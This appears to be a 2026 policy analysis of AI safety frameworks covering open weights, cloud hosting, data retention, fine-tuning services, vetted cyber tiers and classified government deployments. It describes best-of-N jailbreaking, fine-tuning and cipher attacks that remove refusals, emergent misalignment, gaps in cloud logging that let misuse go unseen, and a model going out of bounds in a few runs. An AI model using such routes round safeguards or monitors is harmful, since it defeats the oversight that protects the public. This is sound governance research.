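### What the frameworks say about weights

The companies that keep their best models closed limit the release of weights mostly by implication. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and few of its safeguards against misuse would still work if the weights were published. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that a model with open weights might be unable to pass its red-teaming test. Google DeepMind weighs the benefits of open weights against the risks. All three also require security against theft for sufficiently dangerous models, which would serve little purpose if the weights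 were public.

Tse and colleagues are more explicit, sorting models into three zones. They would allow a full open release for models in the green zone and recommend a staged or restricted release for those in the yellow zone. A model that crosses a red line would stay unreleased until the developer has reassessed it. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but give no figure for the difference.

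This guidance is for developers in general and reads more like recommendations than a promise by Z.AI. But Z.AI has followed a similar approach at least once. In August 2026, citing dual-use risks, it let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 before offering wider access. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The guidance leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This may understate the risk of open release, because developers cannot stop copies running on other people's computers, whereas OpenAI could stop its own agents when they misbehaved in 2026.

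Several other open-weight developers had published no safety framework by the end of 2025. METR counted twelve policies that December, including xAI's but none from Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) had promised in Seoul to publish one.

| Framework | How it treats open weights | What would prevent release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Reassesses the model if its existing reports no longer apply | High capability, unless safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
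| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (2026) | Weighs benefits against risks; requires an assessment before external deployment | No explicit limit, but security requirements imply one |
| Meta, 1.1 (2025) | Takes the planned type of release into account in testing | High or Critical risk, until Meta reduces it to moderate |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Tests the model after specialised fine-tuning | High or Critical risk, until safeguards that withstand realistic attacks reduce it to moderate |
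| Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) | Recommends lower thresholds than for hosted models | Crossing a red line |

### Meta's ceiling and Muse Spark

Meta's framework comes closest to a usable limit. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions require Meta to reduce a High model's risk to a moderate level before releasing it. The 2025 rule was headed "Do not release", and the 2026 version uses the more permissive-sounding "Deploy with mitigations".

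The newer version of Meta's framework is much more specific about releasing weights. Before a release, Meta trains the model further in the relevant risk area to estimate its maximum capability there, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It then tests whether its safeguards hold up against attackers who can also train the model further.

For hacking, Meta provisionally rates a model High if it solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category within ten attempts. Meta then holds back the release until it has run harder tests. A single complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms, for example, would confirm the rating. For open-weight releases, the harder tests include fine-tuned versions of the model.

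In biology, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under attack. An open model would fail this test once somebody trained away its refusals. So if a model is still rated High after fine-tuning, Meta has no obvious way to make its open release acceptable.

Meta published this version on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the closed model a "clean break" from Meta's earlier Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Meta assessed Muse Spark as likely High in chemistry and biology before safeguards, then added protections and released it as the model behind its own assistant.

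In August, Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Keeping the flagship closed and releasing a smaller open model fits the framework well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also gave the company's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026).

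On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two desktop computers, but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who represented the company at the launch, said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

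Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that the open model received extra safety training and passed criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The framework's title differs from the one used in April, so the rules may have changed since then.

If the April rules still applied, Meta would need to show either that the open version was not High in biology even after fine-tuning, or that its safeguards could survive fine-tuning. Safeguards that could do so would be a considerable advance on the published research. Extra safety training alone would not be enough, since gpt-oss had also had extensive safety training and OpenAI's researchers still reduced its refusals to almost zero. The April framework requires Meta to update a model's safety report when the model moves from closed to open release, which is where this evidence would naturally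 go.

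## Cloud marketplaces and fine-tuning services

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still let another company sell access to the model. Amazon does this through Bedrock, Google through Google Cloud, and Microsoft through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Businesses often like to buy this way because the cloud provider already stores their data and bills them. These customers never receive the weights, so the developer can still change or withdraw the model.

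Anthropic has already withdrawn models this way. InfoQ (2026) reports that in June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke all users' access to both, citing a US export control directive. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The other safeguards depend on which company operates the service.

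### Who keeps the records

On the same cloud, either the cloud provider or the model's developer may operate the service. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, where AWS processes the customer's data, and through "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic processes it. Google Cloud has a Google-managed version and an Anthropic-managed one, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that, in that case, flagged conversations stay on Azure for Anthropic to review, while the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's own systems. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft sells some models directly, including OpenAI's, and its own staff analyse those models' prompts and answers for signs of misuse. A company that uses Claude and an OpenAI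 model through the same Azure account may therefore have two firms watching for abuse.

The table shows the normal arrangements, before any exemption.

| Model and seller | What the operator keeps | Who reviews it | Who can waive this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, Foundry | All traffic, for 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable, Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS | Anthropic |
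| Claude Fable, Google Cloud (Google-managed) | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Google; Anthropic's part is unclear | Anthropic has to approve |
| OpenAI models, Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | AWS, in coordination with OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Astra and Sol, Google Cloud | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Google, with automated tools from both companies | OpenAI has to approve |
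| OpenAI models, Azure | Data for abuse monitoring | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The same OpenAI model can thus leave very different records depending on where the customer buys it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock stores traffic to OpenAI's closed models only if a classifier has flagged it. If an attacker splits a plan into steps that each look innocent, an investigator may find nothing to read on Bedrock, whereas Google Cloud would keep the whole conversation for a month.

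AWS and Google can both suspend a customer. AWS first emails the account holder with questions, and may cut off access if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. It does not share stored prompts with the developers, so Anthropic and OpenAI might never learn that a Bedrock customer deserved a ban. Neither cloud company describes warning the other, and a customer who lost access on one could perhaps open an account on the other.

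Google's documentation is unclear about what Anthropic can see. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says Fable 5 customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Perhaps Anthropic's tools scan the data there without copying it, or one of the pages is out of date.

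Google also monitors the use of other companies' strongest models more closely than the use of many of its own. By default, it does not log the prompts that large customers with a negotiated master agreement send to ordinary Gemini models. Google may log these customers' use of a version of Gemini 4 Argon that has fewer restrictions on hacking, but its employees may not read those logs.

### Customers who want nothing kept

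Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after responding. A classifier can still block a harmful request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare that request with earlier ones.

Anthropic illustrates why this matters with "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. The 300 nearly identical requests are easy to spot in a log, even though any single attempt may look unremarkable.

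Anthropic knew in 2024 that it would need such records. Its plan for ASL-3 had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the event, and jailbreak detection with a rapid response. The last two work much better with stored traffic. Anthropic also listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" in the plan as a problem it still had to work on.

For a long time, Anthropic sold its models without data retention anyway. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS keeps no data from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. Google Cloud's *Claude Opus 5 is now available on Agent Platform* advertises Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention.

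This changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every cloud. Two months earlier, it had finished an internal report on how better retention policies could improve its safeguards. Completing the report was a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that the RSP has required since February. The timing suggests that the framework helped bring about the new rule, although the rule is in Anthropic's product terms.

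Customers and partners resisted. PYMNTS reported one objection in *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. At first, AWS customers could use Fable 5 only if they chose a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. Now they only have to permit review by AWS. Within a few months, the job of reading suspicious conversations on Bedrock had moved from Anthropic to AWS, at least officially.

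Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a compromise that it said would protect privacy as well as zero retention does while still letting it police malicious use. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

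This should work well against a thief with a stolen password or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It works badly if the customer organisation itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organisation responsible. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also notes that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many accounts. If those accounts belong to different companies, it is unclear whether anyone can connect the activity.

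The scheme was due to roll out in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. AWS will end this exemption on 31 December 2026. Some companies that build products on Claude may pass the exemption on to their own business customers, which adds another firm between Anthropic and the end user.

### A bank that buys Fable through Bedrock

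Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock for internal work, and Anthropic has approved the bank for zero retention. Fable has extra safeguards in biology. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon.

The list in the table follows Anthropic's account of these measures, with a few from earlier sections added.

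| Safeguard | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Kept | The bank can't alter the weights |
| Real-time classifiers | Kept | Anthropic applies them to all traffic, though it is unclear who operates them on Bedrock |
| More powerful classifiers that search stored traffic | Lost | There is no stored traffic; normally AWS would have it |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Lost | Same reason; normally AWS would do it |
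| Suspending the customer | Moved to AWS | Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, but needs some way to learn of misuse |
| Withdrawing or fixing the model | Kept | Anthropic has to rely on AWS to carry it out |
| Bug bounty and threat intelligence | Kept | Neither depends on the bank's traffic |
| Lifting the classifiers for vetted users | Unclear | Anthropic vets such users by hand, but its role for Bedrock customers is not public |
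| Security of the weights | Partly moved to AWS | The terms between the two companies are not public |

Anthropic's biological safeguards apply on partner clouds, except those that depend on memory. Losing those probably matters little for this bank, because a real-time classifier is the main defense against someone who simply asks how to make a pathogen, and few terrorists have access to a large bank's cloud account. The loss would matter more if a patient attacker had stolen an employee's login.

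When Anthropic processes the data, it may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention. AWS says its own zero-retention setting writes no requests or responses to durable storage, and it mentions no such exception. An attempt to get help with a weapon could therefore leave a record if a bank bought the model directly from Anthropic, but apparently not if it used the same model on Bedrock.

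Outsiders also cannot check that the real-time classifiers run on every channel. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed a lapse in 2026. Its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. They were Anthropic's own workforce rather than a cloud partner's customers, but the lapse shows that classifiers can be off across a whole channel for eleven months.

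### Contracts and the cloud companies' frameworks

A developer applies its framework to a cloud partner mainly through their contract. Version 3.4 of the RSP makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. This review is valuable because, once the contract is signed, the developer will struggle to add a right to access logs or a requirement that the partner install fixes.

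The rule leaves a lot to the officer's judgment, though. Anthropic doesn't define a major contract or list terms that every partnership must contain. It doesn't have to publish the result of the officer's review, and it may redact a Risk Report to honor a contract with a third party, as long as it discloses the redaction. The outside party that checks compliance each year could confirm that the officer reviewed a contract, but wouldn't have to decide whether the terms were good enough.

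The cloud companies' own safety frameworks do little to fill the gap. Amazon's, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops, so it leaves out Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft's, published the same month, is mainly about Microsoft's most capable models, and it is less clear how far it applies to models that Microsoft only hosts. Google DeepMind's is about Google's models.

The cloud companies seem to treat the developer's terms as the standard. AWS looks for violations of its own rules or the developer's, and Google uses its monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. That is reasonable, since the developer knows the model best, but if the contract omits a safeguard, no second framework requires it. One could argue that a company that runs a model for paying customers is deploying it, whoever trained it, so the promises all three companies made in Seoul would apply.

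### Fine-tuning without the weights

Some developers and cloud companies also sell fine-tuning. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy without receiving its weights. An insurer might use this to make the model write letters in the company's style.

As with open weights, fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), which used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and then tested it on 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to undo most of its refusals. Ten examples that only taught the model absolute obedience were also effective, although they contained nothing a filter would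 flag.

The researchers then trained the model on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 32%. This is probably because every example in such a set trains the model to comply, which partly undoes its earlier training to refuse harmful requests.

A determined customer can also hide the purpose of the training. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues first taught GPT-4 a cipher and then trained it on harmful examples written in that cipher. The resulting model followed 99% of harmful instructions written in the cipher. Inspecting the training data, running ordinary safety tests or filtering the conversation would not have revealed the problem.

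*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger effect. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws, it gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A customer might cause something similar by accident by fine-tuning a model on a badly chosen set of old code.

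These results are from older models, and providers have added checks, so the same numbers may not hold today. Starting in 2023, OpenAI screened customers' training data with its moderation tools and GPT-4. By 2025, Microsoft also tested each fine-tuned OpenAI model for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in simulated conversations before letting the customer deploy it. A fine-tuned model could pass all of these tests and still have become more willing to help with a pathogen.

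The separate classifier that reads prompts and answers is probably the better protection, because the customer's training doesn't change it. This classifier is the main advantage of hosted fine-tuning over fine-tuning released weights, though the cipher experiment shows that its protection is incomplete.

OpenAI's scope clause can trigger a reassessment of a model when the company enables fine-tuning, but not each time a customer uploads new data. OpenAI can therefore use the framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to offer for fine-tuning, but it relies on the product's own checks to catch a bad training set.

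Anthropic is less exposed here. It let Bedrock customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, starting in 2024, but its current list of API features includes no fine-tuning service. A developer that offered fine-tuning for a model with dangerous biological knowledge would have good reason to refuse zero data retention for the fine-tuned copies. The training might weaken the model's refusals, and without retention the developer would have no records to show it, so safety would depend almost entirely on the real-time classifiers.

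## Government customers and vetted users

Developers sometimes loosen those classifiers. A security engineer may need a working attack to find out whether a flaw in her company's software is dangerous, but a model with its public safeguards will often refuse to write one. Developers have therefore begun to release the same model at several levels of restriction, with the fewest for customers they have vetted.

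A framework built around one decision, whether to release a model or hold it back, is poorly suited to giving different users different versions. The capability rating applies to the model, but the risk depends on who gets which version. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, for example, doesn't determine whether a bank's security team should have a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one.

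### Clauses on trusted users

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming for sufficiently trusted users. Before sharing a less restricted version of a model with them, Anthropic had to set criteria for doing so and show that other controls would provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic suggested some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. In non-binding plans from the same month, it said it would judge partners on how trustworthy they were and whether their use of the model was beneficial.

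This kind of exception is necessary because a red team would easily get dangerous information out of a model with its filters off. But "equivalent" is a demanding standard. Anthropic can measure how many harmful prompts a classifier misses, but it can't know in advance how many vetted customers will be dishonest.

Version 3.4 no longer mentions criteria or equivalent assurance. It only lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve on. The passage covers only chemical and biological weapons, since the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2024 Anthropic had said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking skills. It has since released models this way, but version 3.4 has no rule for doing so.

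Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can count its list of approved customers as a safeguard for a model rated High. The framework doesn't settle whether vetting customers would be enough for one rated Critical.

### Who decides that a customer is trustworthy?

A customer deserves trust only if it is who it claims to be, has a legitimate purpose, and keeps its accounts secure. An honest laboratory that is careless with passwords would fail the last requirement.

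In biology, qualifications are a poor guide to which users can be trusted. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns well-resourced teams, such as those with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. A legitimate biotech start-up can have similar funding and credentials, so vetting has to establish what the team intends to do, which is harder to document.

The developer vets the same customers it sells to. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports that describe the company's safeguards. The yearly outside review doesn't examine whether a particular customer deserved an exemption. An outside reviewer of a Risk Report could comment on the vetting, but Anthropic doesn't have to commission an outside review for every report.

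Governments have started to influence how models are released. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the US government requested this and that OpenAI told the government who was taking part. It is unclear whether officials could have objected to a partner. The limited release came from that request, not from a clause in the Preparedness Framework.

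Anthropic's policy has moved the other way. Version 2.0 included a promise to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 don't include one.

### One model, several releases

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general customers and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted customers.

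The US Commerce Department treated both products alike, imposing export controls on 12 June and lifting them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Officials may have been worried about the underlying model, which is the same in both.

OpenAI reorganised Daybreak, its access program for security professionals, into two tiers in August 2026. It added a more capable model in November.

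| Version | Who can use it | How it differs from the public product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Looser cyber safeguards around the model, though the model still refuses some requests |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | Customers approved for advanced work, such as developing exploits | OpenAI trained it specifically for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Cyber, through Daybreak Red | Selected Red customers from 5 November, with the rest to follow within weeks | A version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, rated Critical |

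Accounts differ on whether Sol keeps its system-level safeguards in the Blue tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* both describe Sol as running without its system-level cyber guardrails. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes it as running with "system-level safeguards". OpenAI refers to "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", which suggests that it replaced some filters and kept others. A framework that treats vetting as a substitute for filters should specify which filters the vetting replaces.

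GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra at most hacking tasks, including those Astra doesn't refuse, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. So OpenAI gave customers its most capable hacking model on looser terms than the public gets for Astra. The Preparedness Framework has no published standard for either release.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists OpenAI's safeguards, including monitoring designed for cyber tasks, limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and a default rule that API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behavior matches what the user is authorised to do.

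### Do defenders gain first?

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that trusted defenders should have frontier models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. The early results for GPT-6 Cyber support this. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

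According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never qualify for Daybreak.

These figures come from OpenAI's own researchers, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what vetted customers have done with it. They have had little independent verification so far.

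Finding flaws may also be faster than fixing them. CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched everything OpenAI found, but CNA reported that Mozilla had only begun releasing its fixes. If CNA is right, working exploits may have existed for some unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole an approved account could presumably find more flaws at a similar price.

Account theft is a realistic worry because thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak and an attacker needs only one suitable account. Approved networks and stricter identity checks should greatly reduce the risk from a stolen password. They help less against an approved tester who lies about having a client's permission, since OpenAI presumably depends on its customers for that information.

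The model might also attack the wrong target by itself. In runs without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Training on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident may explain part of the improvement.

Restricted access also means that fewer people look for problems. Users of a public model find jailbreaks and often publicise them, but only approved customers can do this for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a system card, so outsiders can at least read the company's own account of the model.

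Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue are too tight and put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a slow approval process can use up much of the defenders' head start.

Vetted access still seems better than the alternatives for a model like GPT-6 Cyber. A public release would help attackers immediately, and withholding the model would make defenders slower to find flaws. But the benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix before comparable models become widely available, and no framework calls for developers to track that.

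### Models on classified networks

A government agency is an unusual vetted customer because the developer can be sure who it is but may not be allowed to see how it uses the model. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks, and it makes a version of Claude called ClaudeGov for such customers. Harris and Cho mention intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude.

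A developer may lose several safeguards at once when it deploys a model for a government customer. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government dropped its claim in court that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. If Anthropic can't alter the deployed model, it presumably can't fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model without the agency's help. This resembles an open-weight release, except that the weights have a single known holder with strong reasons to keep them secret.

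Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy covered this situation fairly well. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, with no exception for governments.

Version 3.4 has no equivalent clause. Its Risk Reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and the riskiest "internally deployed" ones, and a model built only for intelligence agencies is neither. Read literally, the rule also excludes models available only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August does analyse Mythos 5, however. The company therefore seems to read the rule more broadly, but the text does not clearly require it to do the same for ClaudeGov.

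OpenAI's framework applies to external deployments, which would include a sale to a government agency, but its safeguards may not work there. In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings". Classified networks are plausibly among the exceptions.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the best-known conflict over a government deployment, the US Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

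On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to stop contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

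In August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

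The courts disagreed less than these results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The court held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive.

Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its ruling. As of early December the court does not appear to have changed it, so the Defense Department can still exclude Claude. Other agencies still buy from Anthropic. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentions an expanded deal with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government.

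Neither of Anthropic's two limits comes from its safety framework, the RSP, which leaves such concerns largely to the Usage Policy. Anthropic could have accepted both uses without breaking the RSP, but it refused and lost a major customer. The Usage Policy that took effect on 12 November restricts weapons development and unauthorised surveillance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. But government contracts can set different terms, and the public usually can't read them.

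This division of labor makes sense for surveillance, because the objection is about rights and testing the model's abilities wouldn't settle it. The objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, which developers can test, so a framework could specify how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon.

The case also affects safeguards that frameworks do rely on. The appeals court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which Anthropic later resolved. It also included Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. That concern is reasonable for a military customer, but the department could have addressed it by buying a different model. By 1 May, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies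 on its classified systems.

Seventeen former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This may overstate the ruling, which rests on one law and on the court's deference to the government on national security. Still, any developer that negotiates limits with the department now knows that a refusal can lead to such a designation.

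The officials also cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, which suggests that a developer has some bargaining power too if its model is useful enough.

### Who would write the risk analysis?

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model "may come to apply to AI systems deployed within government". A model that helps plan military operations could soon meet the policy's sabotage threshold.

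Anthropic could supply part of the analysis from its own tests. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These arguments are about the models themselves, so they would mostly still apply on a government network, unless Anthropic had trained the government's version differently.

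Much of the remaining argument depends on where the model runs. The report describes Anthropic's internal monitoring, sandboxes and code reviews in detail. It argues that catastrophic harm from use outside the company is less likely than from internal use, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On a classified network, Anthropic might not know which systems the model could reach or whether anyone was reading its logs.

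The agency would know, but Anthropic's procedures don't suit classified information. The company promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, many of whom would presumably lack the necessary clearance. Outside reviewers may see everything the law allows, but the law would bar them from seeing the most relevant facts. Anthropic would probably leave classified details out of the report entirely, so it would have no redaction to disclose.

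The most workable arrangement is probably for the agency to analyse its own use and the developer to analyse the model. A body with clearance and no stake in the contract, such as a government testing institute, would need to read both analyses together. A company's framework can't oblige an agency to take part, but the developer could make this a condition of sale, along with access to logs or the power to withdraw a faulty model.

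The appeals court's reasoning makes it harder for developers to ask for such conditions. One reason it gave for treating Anthropic as a risk was that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, update it. So the control a developer would need to guard against sabotage by its model could count as evidence that the developer itself is a threat.

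## What legislation added

Three laws bear directly on safety frameworks: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Companies had already written most of the clauses on new ways of using models into their frameworks. The laws made some of these clauses legal duties, and SB 53 also required companies to report regularly to the state about models they use internally.

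### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch". It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their largest models and comply with it, but sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

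The law defines "deploy" fairly broadly, as making a model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This covers a preview for fifty vetted firms, a sale through a cloud marketplace and a release of weights. It excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so lending a checkpoint to an outside tester is not a deployment. Most of the companies' own definitions left that case unclear.

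SB 53 deals with internal use separately because a company's own staff are not a third party. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't define "extensively", just as OpenAI never defined "large-scale".

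The reporting duty departs further from what companies had promised. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can propose another "reasonable schedule", and it doesn't have to send a summary if it has made no assessment.

Legislators exempted these summaries from public records requests, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what a company tells the state with what it publishes.

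SB 53 also avoids one weakness of the marginal-risk argument for open weights. A developer may discount dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't discount information just because a competitor's open model already provides it, much as in Meta's revised framework.

SB 53 does little about government customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It therefore does not clearly fill the gap that Anthropic's policy leaves for models on classified networks. A cloud company that only resells a model has no duties for it under SB 53, because those duties fall on whoever trained the model.

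### The European code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more detailed. The code came out on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

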